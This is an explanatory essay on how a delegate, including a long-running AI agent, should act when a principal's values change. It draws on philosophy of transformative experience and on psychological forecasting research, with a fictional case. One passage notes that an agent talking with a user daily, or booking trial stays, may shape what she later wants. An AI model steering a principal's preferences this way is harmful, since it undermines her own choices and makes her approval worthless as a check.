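# Acting for someone whose values may change during a long delegation

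## Long delegations and the ways a principal can change

In a long delegation, a person hands a task to a delegate for months or years, and the delegate makes many choices that nobody reviews individually. The principal is the person the delegate acts for. The delegate may be a solicitor, a trustee, a relative with a power of attorney or, increasingly, an AI agent, which is a language model connected to software tools that let it send messages, make bookings and spend money.

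During a long delegation, a principal may experience something that changes what they care about, such as the birth of a child, an illness or a religious conversion. The delegate's instructions then reflect the principal's old values rather than their new ones. Philosophers call the person with the old values the earlier self, and the same person with the new values the later self. Should the delegate serve the earlier self, the later self, or somehow both? The problem is an old one in medicine and law, and AI agents that can work for very long periods have given it a new form.

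### Preferences, values and utility

A preference is a ranking of options. Someone prefers a flat on a side street to one on a main road if, taking everything into account, they want it more. Values are the things a person cares about for their own sake, such as quiet, discovery, family or faith. Preferences usually come from values and beliefs together. For example, a person who values quiet prefers the side street only as long as they believe it is quiet.

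Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the values of one self at one time. Since outcomes are seldom certain, decision theorists use expected utility, which they calculate by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose a researcher is deciding whether to apply for a grant. Winning has a utility of 50 for her, losing after weeks of wasted effort has −10, and not applying has 0. If her chance of winning is 40%, applying has an expected utility of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × (−10) = 14. That is higher than 0, so she tells her delegate to apply.

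Now suppose she learns that the field is crowded and her real chance is 10%. The sum becomes 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × (−10) = −4, so she calls off the application. She might also call it off with her chances unchanged if she came to care less about the work and winning was worth only 10 to her: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−10) = −2. Her beliefs changed in the first case and her values in the second, but her delegate receives the same message in both and can't tell from it alone which changed. Much of what follows depends on that difference.

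### How long AI agents now work, and what they remember

Anthropic's guide *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that run indefinitely. Such an agent sleeps most of the time. When a timer or a signal from another program wakes it, it works without direct supervision, saves a record of what happened, and goes back to sleep. Agents in commercial use also spend much of their time waiting. Prakash's *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (2026) describes a stock-ordering agent that waits two days for a manager to approve a price and then three weeks for the goods, while the supplier may raise the price or stop answering.

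Agents can also work for days. Anthropic reported that dozens of Claude agents spent 11 days writing a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with only occasional high-level instructions from one researcher. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The agents succeeded once they had a shared map of which theorems depended on which.

These are spans of calendar time, and they are easily confused with the better-known "time horizon" that the evaluation group METR publishes for many of the leading models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, timed on human experts, that an agent is expected to complete at a given success rate. It measures the difficulty of the work, and an agent may finish a task far faster than the expert did. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving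 rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence in November. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the best models now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

Agents' judgement is further behind. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Being able to keep running for a year does not make an agent fit to decide where someone should live. Nobody has yet completed a five-year delegation to an agent of this kind, since ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022.

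What an agent remembers about its user matters at least as much as how long it runs. ChatGPT carries a user's preferences, projects and constraints from one conversation to the next, and OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which introduced the current memory system in 2026, discusses use over many years. The 2024 version mostly kept what users told it to keep, and its notes went out of date. The current version reviews past conversations in the background and updates its notes. In August, for example, it would change a note about a trip planned for July to say that the user has taken it. Users can read a summary of these notes and correct it.

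An agent can tell from a calendar that a user's trip is over, but not that the user no longer wants to live abroad. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws 14 principles from 106 studies. Two of them are that an agent's memory should hold the user's goals and values as well as past actions, and that the agent should keep watching what users do, because the preferences people state at the start drift and often don't match their behaviour. An outdated record does more harm as agents begin to choose their own work. *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (Slashdot, 2026), relaying a report in Wired, described an unreleased mode for the coding agent Codex that would use its knowledge of the user to decide what to do next.

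### Six things that can happen to a principal

Suppose a man asks a delegate to buy him a house by the sea within two years, but after a year tells the delegate to stop. His message has at least six possible explanations, and only some of them raise the question of whose preferences count.

He may have new information, such as a survey showing that the cliff is retreating by two metres a year. Or his circumstances may have changed, because he has lost his job and cannot afford the house. His earlier and later selves don't conflict in either case. A delegate can check this by imagining giving the new fact to the man as he was a year ago. He would have called off the search himself, so a delegate who stops is serving both selves.

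Passing temptation is a little harder. Suppose the principal spends a weekend in a car showroom and wants to put a deposit on a sports car, but by Tuesday he is glad that nobody let him. The conflict was real but one-sided, because he held the same view before and after the weekend and doesn't stand by the wish once it has passed. A delegate who waits until Tuesday has usually done enough. The case becomes difficult again if he foresaw the temptation and ordered the delegate in advance to ignore him.

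In the central case, his values have changed. He has joined a religious community inland, wants to live among its members, and no longer cares about the sea. He has learned no fact that would have persuaded him a year ago, when he might have been dismayed to hear of the change. The new wish is not a passing mood either. His earlier and present selves are both competent and each stands by what it wants, but the delegate cannot satisfy both.

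If he has instead lost capacity, the same conflict arises, and so does a further one. Dementia has left him unable to follow what buying a house involves, yet he is plainly content in his present flat and distressed by talk of moving. The further conflict is over whether that contentment should settle the matter or only be weighed alongside the old instruction. Philosophers and lawyers use the word "authority" for the standing of a self's wishes to settle what the delegate does. Someone can think that his present wishes matter a great deal and still deny that they have authority.

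A delegate may also have reason to doubt a principal's new wish if it was produced by manipulation. For example, an adviser who earns commission on inland flats might play on the principal's fear of isolation for months, until the principal sincerely wants to buy one. The wish may feel to the principal like any other change of heart, but a delegate who simply obeys it will help the manipulation succeed.

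In real life, these explanations often apply together. A new parent learns things that no book conveyed, has less money and sleep, and may also come to care about different things. A sensible delegate would first set aside whatever the new facts explain, since the earlier and later selves don't disagree about that part, and treat the rest as the actual disagreement.

### Mara

Mara, the example used throughout, is fictional, as are the numbers in her case. She has no children, and she asks an AI agent to spend five years building her a research career abroad by finding posts, applying for them, and arranging visas and money. In month 14 she has a child, and what she cares about changes. Parenthood is a standard philosophical example of a transformative experience, which teaches a person something they could not have known without it and also changes their core preferences.

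At that point the agent can sign a binding contract for a post overseas, commit to a home near Mara's family, pay to keep both options open for three months, or let both lapse. The two selves score each choice from 0 to 100.

| Option | Earlier self | Later self |
|---|---|---|
| A: sign the binding overseas contract | 90 | 20 |
| B: commit to a home near her family | 30 | 80 |
| C: pay to keep both open for three months | 70 | 65 |
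| D: let both lapse | 40 | 40 |

If the salary, the childcare and everything else about the overseas post are as Mara expected when she gave the instruction, the gap between the columns comes only from her values.

Both selves score C above D, so an agent that can afford C has no reason to let both possibilities lapse, whichever self it serves. Choosing between A and B is harder. Choosing A over B gains 60 points on the earlier self's scale and loses 60 on the later self's. These figures cancel only if a point means the same amount to both selves, and nothing in the table guarantees that. Option C is an attractive compromise because it comes second for each of them, but it runs out after three months, and the agent then still faces the choice between A and B.

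### Why not ask her?

Very often, the agent should simply ask Mara, and no theory of changing selves is needed. The agent sends a message in month 14, she replies that she wants the home near her family, and the agent commits to it. People are free to withdraw most instructions they give. If asked, the earlier Mara would probably have said she expected the agent to check with her before signing anything binding in her name. Designers already build in such checks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* for August 2026 describe scheduled tasks in which any action that requires approval pauses until the user has reviewed it.

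Still, asking the principal what she wants is not entirely neutral, because only her later self can reply. Her earlier self survives in the agent's records and in any commitments the agent has made on her behalf. An agent that asks and then obeys therefore gives authority to whichever self is there to answer. Usually nobody would object, but in four kinds of case asking is impossible, comes too late or begs the question.

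Sometimes the agent cannot reach Mara. Suppose she is in intensive care after the birth and both offers expire on Friday. If the agent waits for her approval, it has in effect chosen D, which scores 40 with both selves and which neither would pick over C. Paying for three more months would give the agent time to reach her, but many real deadlines cannot be extended at any price. The agent then has to act on somebody's values or accept whatever happens when the deadline passes.

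Irreversible steps taken earlier pose a less obvious problem. By month 14 the agent may have given up Mara's tenancy, turned down a post in her home town and spent her savings on a foreign qualification. Few of these steps seemed important at the time, and asking about every one would defeat the purpose of delegating; Zhu and colleagues report that people have little patience with non-urgent interruptions. If the agent asks Mara now, it learns only which of the remaining options she prefers. But the decision that mattered may have come in month 6, when she still had her earlier values.

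Her original instructions may also have ruled out asking her. For example, they may have warned that her family would press her to come home, and told the agent to sign the contract even if she wavered. This is a self-binding instruction, or Ulysses contract, which is an order to ignore the later, contrary wishes of the person who gives it. If the agent asks her anyway and follows her reply, it has already decided that the instruction isn't binding.

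Finally, the agent's own actions may determine what the principal comes to want. Suppose it can book Mara a long trial stay at either the overseas laboratory or a house near her family, and either stay would leave her wanting to remain there. She will later approve of whichever one the agent books, so her approval is no evidence that it booked the right one. The influence can also be less deliberate. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the effects of prolonged chatbot use, counts shifts in users' beliefs and goals among the risks and argues that memory and personalisation increase such risks. An agent that has talked with Mara most days for 14 months may already have influenced what she will say when it asks what she wants.

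## Transformative experience and what a principal can settle in advance

In month 1, before she had a child or much history with the agent, Mara could have tried to avoid these difficulties by writing a paragraph telling it what to do if she became a parent. People do much the same when they make wills or sign powers of attorney. But she would have been writing about a life she had never lived, for a later self whose values she might not share. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people cannot make rational decisions about such a life in the way they usually try to. Critics have found real gaps in her argument, but the part that holds up still limits what Mara's paragraph could do.

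### Two ways an experience can transform someone

In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of her book *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul imagines a one-time offer to become a vampire. Everyone you know has accepted and loves the new life, but none of them can explain it to a human. The offer is hard to assess for two separate reasons.

Becoming a vampire would be epistemically transformative, because you could learn what the experience is like only by having it. Paul borrows an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson, in which a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room knows all the science of colour but still learns something when she walks out and sees a red fire engine. Becoming a vampire would also be personally transformative, because it would change your core preferences or what it is like to be you.

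A transformative experience both teaches a person something they could not have learned without it and changes what they care about, but either can happen alone. A person who first eats durian, a pungent fruit from Southeast Asia, learns a taste that no description had conveyed but is otherwise unchanged. A lawyer may stop caring about promotion over ten years of ordinary work without experiencing anything she couldn't have imagined. *Transformative Experience* (Villiger, 2024), a review of the debate, describes a similar category, proposed by Havi Carel and Ian Kidd, in which many small experiences add up to a transformation that no single one produced. Gaining a sense often does both. A man deaf from birth who gets a cochlear implant learns what hearing is like, and if he has built his life around the Deaf community, he may also come to want a different life. Paul thinks parenthood does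 both for most people, though she accepts that some parents keep the preferences they had.

Carel and Kidd also point out that people do not choose many of their transformations, such as those caused by illness. Paul's argument concerns people deciding whether to undergo an experience, whereas a principal writing instructions is deciding what should happen after one, whether or not she chose it. She still needs the same knowledge, because she too is ranking outcomes that only her later self will live through.

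### Paul's argument

*What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul 2015) applies the idea to having a first child. Paul starts from ordinary decision theory, in which a person needs at least a rough value for each outcome to choose rationally. Rules designed for people who don't know the probabilities also require such values. The "maximin" rule, for example, picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, so applying it requires knowing how bad the worst outcomes are. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant can choose the steak as the safe option because she has eaten good and bad steak before, but someone who has never tasted Vegemite, or anything like it, cannot rank it against marmalade by taste under any rule.

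The next premise is that in a personal decision, an outcome's value depends largely on what it is like for the person who lives it. Other things count too, but the unknown part may outweigh them. Suppose everything Mara can assess about the overseas post, such as the salary and the laboratory, puts it 30 points ahead of a home near her family. If raising a child far from her parents could add or subtract as much as 80 points, the real difference lies anywhere between −50 and +110, so she can't tell which option is better. Paul would say that Mara can't justify even the figure of 80.

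Third, Mara cannot know in advance what having a child is like, because she has never had one. On Paul's account, she is in the same position as the colour scientist before leaving the room. She might guess the outcome's value correctly, but that would be lucky rather than rational.

The last premise is that the experience may change a person's preferences. Even if Mara could picture the new life in detail, she would be judging it by values that the experience may replace. The vampires' enthusiasm is suspect because they have vampires' preferences. Paul gives this premise more weight in her book than in the article.

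Paul concludes that nobody can rationally choose either to have a first child or to stay childless on the basis of what they think having a child would be like. She doesn't say that either choice is wrong, and she allows that someone might choose rationally for other reasons, such as moral ones. The argument implies that Mara could not have filled in the later self's column of scores in month 1, because those scores became available only after the birth.

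### Can she know what it will be like?

Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, uses her own life to answer the third premise. She had partly parental feelings for a sister seven years younger, and she had watched a close friend's first months with a baby and come to love the baby herself. When her own child arrived, she felt a joy she had never felt before, but she had known it was coming, and much of the rest was as she had imagined. Harman also distinguishes not knowing what will happen from not knowing what it would be like. A woman may not know whether she will have an easy baby or postnatal depression, which is ordinary uncertainty, but she may still know a good deal about what each would be like, particularly if she has been depressed before.

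Other critics rely on more modest resemblances. Meena Krishnamurthy, whose argument appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, holds that people can know what having a child is like from similar experiences, such as babysitting or raising a cat, which share some elements with parenthood. Sharadin (2015) argues that reasonable expectations based on known facts are enough for a rational choice. For example, parents are short of sleep and money, and plenty of childless people have been short of both.

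Paul replies that looking after other people's children differs in kind from having one's own, partly because it doesn't bring the hormonal changes of new parenthood. She tells Harman that if Harman knew what was coming, parenthood wasn't transformative for her, because she had already made the relevant discovery. This keeps the definition intact, but whether an experience counts as transformative now depends on the person. A principal who has half-raised a younger brother can write about parenthood with some understanding that a colleague without that experience lacks, but a delegate reading their instructions would see no difference.

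A second group of critics blames weak imagination. Amy Kind argues that picturing parenthood differs only in degree from picturing a first evening of babysitting, so someone with a good enough imagination could scale up from babysitting to parenthood. Nomy Arpaly thinks people's imaginations are "crappy". They overlook details, and they trust their own picture so much that they disregard better evidence, as when a family refuses to believe a depressed relative's account of depression. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that neither view works well for gaining a sense, since a person deaf from birth has little to scale up from. If Kind and Arpaly are right about parenthood, the knowledge is available in principle, but a principal with an ordinary imagination still doesn't have it when she writes her instructions. On Arpaly's account, she may also feel sure that she has it, which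 gives her a further reason for caution.

### Knowing the value without knowing the feeling

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) raise a more damaging objection in *Expecting the Unexpected*. They accept Paul's claim that the experience is unknowable, but argue that someone can rationally judge its value without knowing what it is like. Their main example is the Mystery Closet, a fairground attraction that thousands of customers have entered. Hardly any had met the experience before, and every one of them says they greatly valued it. Someone who has no idea what happens inside still has excellent evidence that she would value it, and since entry is free, she should go in. Harman makes the same point with a mysterious box, and adds a horrible version that nobody should open.

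Besides testimony, such evidence can come from behavior. Dougherty and colleagues describe a dog on a beach, chasing a gull with its tail wagging. The dog is plainly having a good time, although no human knows what being a dog is like. Similar experiences also provide evidence, so a person who has hated every intensely salty food has reason to expect to hate Vegemite. When the evidence is mixed, the probabilities should reflect that. If half of those who try durian like it and half feel slightly sick, a newcomer should give each result a probability of 0.5 and decide according to how much she minds the risk.

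Paul answers that someone who chooses this way is no longer choosing on the basis of what the experience will be like. Paul (2019) observes that a woman can be told she will be happier as a mother and still not know what being a mother will be like. Her critics agree, but dispute whether the woman needs to know what it will be like. Paul thinks she does because of authenticity, which means roughly that people should decide the course of their own lives from their own point of view. She imagines Sally, who has always expected a child to make her happy but stays childless purely because the statistics favour it. Paul finds this bizarre, and finds it just as bizarre when Anne, who has always expected motherhood to make her miserable, has a child because the statistics favour having one.

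Dougherty and colleagues see nothing odd in Anne's behaviour. She has learned something about how well her preferences will be satisfied and acted on it. They think Paul conflates two meanings of "first-personal". A decision can be first-personal because the chooser imagines herself in the outcome, or because she aims to satisfy her own desires. Authenticity plausibly requires the second, which is compatible with relying on testimony. This seems right as far as it goes, since a person can trust good evidence about herself over what she imagines without being inauthentic.

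Good evidence about such experiences may not exist, however. Paul stresses that parents' reports vary widely, and Sarah Moss, again according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains why even an accurate average may not apply to a particular person. If half of all women who give birth call it miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do, a pregnant woman who may decline one cannot take 50% as her own chance. To use a statistic, a person must be able to rule out belonging to a smaller group for which the figure is different, which philosophers call an alternative reference class. When an experience changes people deeply, perhaps nobody knows which of a person's traits would put her in such a group. Harman imagines a trusted adviser who has figures for people of the same personality and circumstances. Such an adviser would solve the problem, but in 2015 Paul judged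 research of that kind to be at an early stage.

Dougherty and colleagues accept that sparse or conflicting evidence is a real obstacle, but deny that transformation has anything to do with it. They borrow Adam Elga's example of a stranger who pulls from a bag a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Nobody can say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste, even though the example involves no unfamiliar experience. The point is fair, but learning that her difficulty is common will give a principal little comfort.

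Paul allows exceptions. According to Villiger, she accepts that when scientists can predict very accurately how good or bad an outcome will be, as with heroin, a choice can be both rational and authentic even if the person hasn't imagined that outcome. She also accepts that anyone can rationally refuse to swim with hungry sharks. Daoust (2021), in *Transformative Experiences, Rational Decisions and Shark Attacks*, tries to explain why the shark case is different. He argues that a transformative choice is a problem only if it could satisfy some of the core preferences a person might acquire and frustrate others. A shark attack would frustrate all of them, so a person can rationally refuse without knowing which ones they would acquire.

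All this leaves the fourth premise mostly intact. Dougherty and colleagues acknowledge that standard decision theory bases its recommendations on people's current preferences and doesn't address future ones. They regard this as an old problem unrelated to unknowable experiences, and the case of the lawyer who slowly lost interest in promotion suggests they are right. Testimony does little to solve it, because the people who testify have already changed. One of Paul's vampires was a vegetarian Buddhist who was bitten against her will and now loves being a vampire. Harman raises a related worry about parents, who may reasonably be glad that their child exists even if their lives would have gone better without one. She thinks talking to them about their reasons can often reveal this. An agent that only counts satisfied parents would miss it.

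### Choosing for discovery, and aspiring

If Mara cannot base an instruction on what her later life will be like, she may be able to base it on the value of discovery. Paul proposes that a person can rationally choose a transformative experience because she wants to find out what it is like and who she will become. As Bykvist (2015) puts it in *Transformative Experience*, his review of Paul's book, this discovery has value whether the experience turns out good or bad.

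Few philosophers have accepted Paul's appeal to the value of discovery. Villiger collects three objections. First, if the unknown feel of an experience can outweigh every other consideration, Paul needs to explain why it can't outweigh the value of discovery too. Second, it is unclear what sort of value discovery has. If the value lies in how discovering feels, nobody can know it beforehand, and if it lies elsewhere, the unknown feel of the experience might outweigh it. Third, the value of discovery doesn't help someone choose between two new lives. *Choosing to be changed* adds that the appeal to discovery overlooks both a person's practical identity, the commitments she already lives by, and moral reasons, since having a baby mainly to see what happens shows little concern for the baby.

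Discovery still gives a principal something definite to write. Mara could tell the agent, "I want to find out what working abroad is like, so don't hold back because I might dislike it." The agent could then book her a year at a foreign laboratory without having to predict that she would enjoy it. After that year, though, she will have found out, and discovery gives her no reason to stay for four more. It also doesn't help the agent choose in month 14 between living overseas with a child and living near her family with a child, because both would be new to her.

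Agnes Callard's account suits a long task better. She describes aspiration, the gradual process by which people come to hold a value they can't yet fully see. A beginner at a wine tasting doesn't appreciate what she is drinking and has only a vague idea of what appreciating it would involve, but she wants to become someone who does. Callard calls her reasons "proleptic", meaning that they are provisional and directed at a good she doesn't yet properly grasp. They let her act rationally from the start. Callard thinks even parenthood is less abrupt than Paul suggests, since many people spend years thinking their way towards it.

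A principal who aspires to become a different kind of person can ask the agent to be patient. Mara might write: "I want to become a scientist who is at home in another country. I expect to be lonely and bad at it at first, so don't treat a miserable first winter as a change of mind." The agent then knows what she is aiming for and has some idea of which complaints to discount. But if Mara has a child and no longer wants to become that scientist, the agent can't rely on those reasons for patience, and her old aspiration doesn't rank science against a value she didn't have at the time. The agent would also have to tell a hard winter from a real change of mind, and the two can look alike from outside for months.

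### When somebody else does the choosing

Unlike the choosers discussed so far, a delegate chooses for someone else, which removes one of Paul's obstacles. Krister Bykvist and Orri Stefánsson stress in *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice* (2017) that her conclusion depends on what she sees as a cultural ideal, in which people decide how to live by imagining the lives they might have. Nobody holds a trustee to that ideal. Delegates normally work from the kind of evidence that Paul thinks inadequate for Sally. A solicitor with no children, for example, can choose a school for a client's daughter from inspection reports and other parents' opinions, and the client would be alarmed if he relied instead on imagining himself as a father.

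Suppose Mara asks the agent in month 2 to plan for the possibility of a child, and it finds that new parents in her field fall into two groups. The first group comes to care most about home, and would score the overseas contract 20 and the house near family 80. The second stays devoted to work, and would score them 85 and 35. If 70% of parents belong to the first group, the expected scores for Mara's later self are 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 85 = 39.5 for the contract and 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 35 = 66.5 for the house. This gives the agent a usable estimate without it having to imagine what parenthood would be like for her. But Moss's objection still applies. If only 30% of parents who had already planned a career abroad belong to the first group, the scores become 65.5 for the contract and 48.5 for the house, which reverses the recommendation. The recommendation changes at about 45%, so the agent would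 need to know fairly precisely which parents Mara resembles.

An agent has a much stronger case for using statistics to make arrangements around a transformative change than to decide on the change itself. If it used them to decide, someone could fairly object that the life is still Mara's and that the agent has merely done Sally's bizarre reasoning for her. Farbod Akhlaghi, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues for a moral duty not to interfere when others choose such experiences in order to discover who they will become. An agent would breach that duty if it delayed Mara's fertility appointments because parents report lower satisfaction, even if its figures were sound, but it could use similar figures to choose a city with good nurseries without breaching it.

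Paul's other obstacle remains, because the calculation worked only when the agent had scores for each group. The agent might easily know how many researchers move home after having a child but not how strongly they come to feel about it, and then it can't calculate an expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses hearing parents who must decide, usually before their deaf child is three, whether the child should have a cochlear implant. Neither of the two people the child might become could put a value on the life they didn't have, so the ordinary methods fail even though the parents are choosing for someone else. Unlike an infant, Mara has earlier values to go by, but they are her earlier self's values and they favour the contract.

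Even with a perfect forecast of the later scores, the agent still wouldn't know which set of scores to obey. In *Whose Preferences?* (2020), Paul makes this point about families deciding for a relative with dementia. They often ask what their relative "really wants", and she argues that there may be no answer that holds across time, because the selves before and after the change want different things and share no higher preference that could settle the conflict. In that case, a family that can't find an answer hasn't failed in its duty. If Paul is right, an AI agent under orders to serve Mara's "true preferences" is in the same position, and collecting more data about her won't change it. Richard Pettigrew's proposal to weigh the selves' utilities together is one way to decide without such an answer, but it needs both sets of scores.

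### What Mara can put in writing

An instruction is meaningful here if the person giving it understands what she is asking for and the delegate can tell what would count as carrying it out. Whether it should still bind her after she has changed is a separate question.

Mara can set limits that any later self would be glad of. She does not need to know what motherhood is like to write "never leave me without health cover or somewhere to live", since Daoust's reasoning about sharks applies to destitution too. She can also say how the agent should find things out, perhaps by consulting two named colleagues who moved abroad with babies, and how much it may spend on waiting, perhaps three months' fees to keep both options open. Such instructions can include Edna Ullmann-Margalit's advice to approach big changes in small, reversible steps. Mara can also give orders that rest on reasons other than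 how her life will feel, such as a promise to a co-author to finish a project, which she understands as well in month 1 as she ever will.

Mara can even write "sign the overseas contract whether or not I have had a child". The order is clear and truthfully records what she wants in month 1. But she cannot honestly add "because I will be happier there as a mother". That is a claim about her later self's scores, and the agent could gather more evidence about it from other parents than she has. The agent should treat it as a guess and give it no extra weight for coming from Mara.

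The instruction "Do whatever I would want once I am a mother" has almost no content in month 1, although it looks like the safest one a principal could give. It identifies the principal's future self as the one to serve, but doesn't specify what she will want. The agent must take many irreversible steps before anyone can ask her, so it has to forecast her wishes, and it can follow the instruction only as well as it forecasts them.

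## How well people and their proxies predict later preferences

An agent told to do whatever Mara would want as a mother could forecast her preferences by asking Mara before the birth, asking someone who knows her well, or using a model trained on her past choices. Researchers have tested versions of all three methods, but mostly on personality, happiness or medical treatment. Few have studied the kind of values that would determine where she should live.

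### Predicting one's own change

The best-known finding is the "end of history illusion", people's tendency to think they have changed a lot but will change little from now on. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) reports surveys of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, most of them recruited through the website of a French television programme. Some said how much they had changed over the past ten years, and others how much they expected to change over the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change than those ten years older remembered. This was true of personality, favourites such as music and holidays, and core values, which 2,717 people rated for importance.

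In a smaller study of 170 people, those thinking of their current favourite band would pay an average of $129 to see it in ten years' time, while those thinking of their favourite from ten years earlier would pay only $80 to see it the following week. A principal who tells a delegate to spend heavily on what she loves today may also be overestimating how long her tastes will last. But Jarrett (2013) points out in *"The end of history illusion" illusion* that the second group knew how their old band had turned out. They might have disliked its later albums or seen it several times already.

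Jarrett also objects that the main studies did not follow people over time, so participants may have exaggerated how much they had changed. Quoidbach and colleagues had tried to rule this out with an American survey that measured the personalities of 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. On a scale where 1 means no change, the two measurements scored 0.52. Remembered change in the French sample scored almost the same, 0.51, while predicted change scored 0.65. This suggests that people remembered their past change fairly accurately but predicted too little future change, although the two surveys used different questionnaires.

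The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg found a deeper problem, which *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013) explains with an example. Someone scores 50 out of 100 for extraversion and expects to move 15 points, but doesn't know in which direction. Their best single prediction is 50, halfway between 35 and 65, so they seem to expect no change. Quoidbach and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They asked another 1,163 people directly how much they would change "as a person", and the gap was still there.

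Their study of favourites has a similar weakness. A woman who sees a 40% chance that each of her five favourites will change should expect two of them to change. But if she must answer "same" or "different" for each one, "same" is more likely to be right each time. Participants answered on a four-point scale, from certainly the same to certainly different, and the researchers then reduced these answers to two categories. On the full scale, the effect remained but was only about a third as large.

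Some people who expect to stay as they are may be right. *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* reports that adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted over the past ten years but expected no further rise. These beliefs roughly match how those traits develop on average.

Following the same people over time is a better test. For *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (2017), Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky questioned 155 American students twice, a year apart, and 203 graduating students twice, four months apart. On most measures, including values, the students changed more than they had predicted, although they had expected to improve rather than stay the same. In the first group, students whose personality scores fell by an average of 12 points out of 100 had predicted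 a rise of nearly 4, while those whose scores rose by 13 had predicted a rise of almost 8.

Part of this apparent change may be noise, because a person who answers a vague question slightly differently on two days will appear to have changed. Molouki and colleagues used a short personality scale and a longer one, and the short one was less reliable. When people other than the students took both scales twice within two weeks, their answers correlated at 0.80 on the short scale and 0.92 on the longer one. The students did not underestimate their change on the longer scale.

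Two teams have also disagreed over what a long-running American survey shows about life satisfaction. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, concluded that people systematically underestimate how much theirs will change. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, replied that most people don't. In their sample of 2,390 adults over nine years, life satisfaction changed by an average of 0.97 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and people had predicted an average of 0.82. Only 36% had expected too little change, while 38% were accurate and 26% had expected too much. The two conclusions are compatible because a minority can lower the average prediction, and the average shortfall was small.

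Those percentages ignore direction, so someone who expected to rise by two points and instead fell by two counts as accurate. When Busseri and Harris took direction into account, only 29% to 34% of each age group had predicted accurately. That figure matters more to a delegate than the average does, because a delegate serves one person and needs to know which way she will change.

### Predicting feelings

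People usually overestimate how strong their feelings about a future event will be and how long they will last, which psychologists call the impact bias. Mathony and Messerli (2022), in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, used research on this bias to test Paul's claim that people cannot imagine beforehand what a transformative experience will be like. They took the studies that measured general happiness from an earlier meta-analysis and sorted them by whether the event was transformative, like a serious disease, or ordinary, like a football match. The average error was 0.71 standard deviations in the four transformative studies, which had 926 participants, and 0.70 in the 44 others, which had 4,104.

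Mathony and Messerli conclude that Paul's main argument is mistaken, because transformation doesn't make forecasts any worse. Four studies are limited evidence for that conclusion, though they are some evidence against her argument. The result also gives a principal little reassurance, since forecasts are moderately bad whether or not an experience is transformative. It also concerns happiness rather than values. Mara might correctly predict that she would be happy as a mother without foreseeing that she would stop wanting the career.

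The size of the error is in dispute. Levine and colleagues, who carried out the original meta-analysis, attribute much of it to how researchers ask their questions. They argue that people predict their feelings about an event quite well, and that the error appears mainly when researchers compare those predictions with how people feel in general.

Forecasts over short periods are more accurate. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026), 209 people predicted their feelings for the next day and the next week on a scale from 0 to 100, then recorded their actual feelings when prompted several times a day. They overestimated their negative feelings by about 6 points for the next day and 16 for the next week. In a second study, 69 people predicted each morning how the day's least welcome event would make them feel, and were off by only about 0.15 points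 on a five-point scale.

People in both studies could also tell, to a modest degree, which days or events would be better or worse than usual. This is useful to a delegate, who only needs to rank two options correctly to choose between them. If Mara overestimates by 20 points how much she will enjoy each of two flats, she still picks the right one. But the people in these studies had much the same values when they made a forecast as when they lived through the day. Mara's two selves rank the overseas contract and the home near her family in opposite orders, so a forecast could get her ranking wrong.

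### Illness and disability, seen from outside and inside

Healthy people tend to rate life with a serious disability much lower than disabled people rate their own lives. For *The disability paradox* (1999), Albrecht and Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people, and just over half of those with moderate or serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (2005), Riis and colleagues had dialysis patients and similar healthy people record their moods on handheld computers for a week. The two groups' moods hardly differed, but the healthy participants had expected dialysis to make people much less happy than it did.

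One explanation is that healthy people make a forecasting error. They picture the machine and the needles and forget that patients get used to them and spend most of the week doing other things. Another is that patients come to care about different things, so a life they would once have rated poorly is good by their present values. Patients may also use the rating scale differently, with "good" coming to mean good for someone on dialysis. The ratings alone don't show which has happened. A delegate should correct a forecasting error, but a change of values raises the question of whose values count.

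Even people who have lived with a condition can differ on how good life with it is. *Misremembering colostomies?* (Smith et al., 2006) compared people living with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body, with people whose colostomies had been reversed. The former patients rated life with a colostomy lower than the current patients did. They may have remembered it inaccurately, or they may have judged it by the standards of the life they had gone back to.

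### Whether treatment preferences last

Medicine offers the most direct evidence on recorded instructions, because researchers can ask people which treatments they would want and then ask again later. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma et al., 2014) reviews such research. In 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. Seriously ill patients were more consistent than older people without serious illness, and refusals of treatment were more stable than requests for it. Nine of the studies examined whether preferences changed after people's health changed, and they showed no consistent link.

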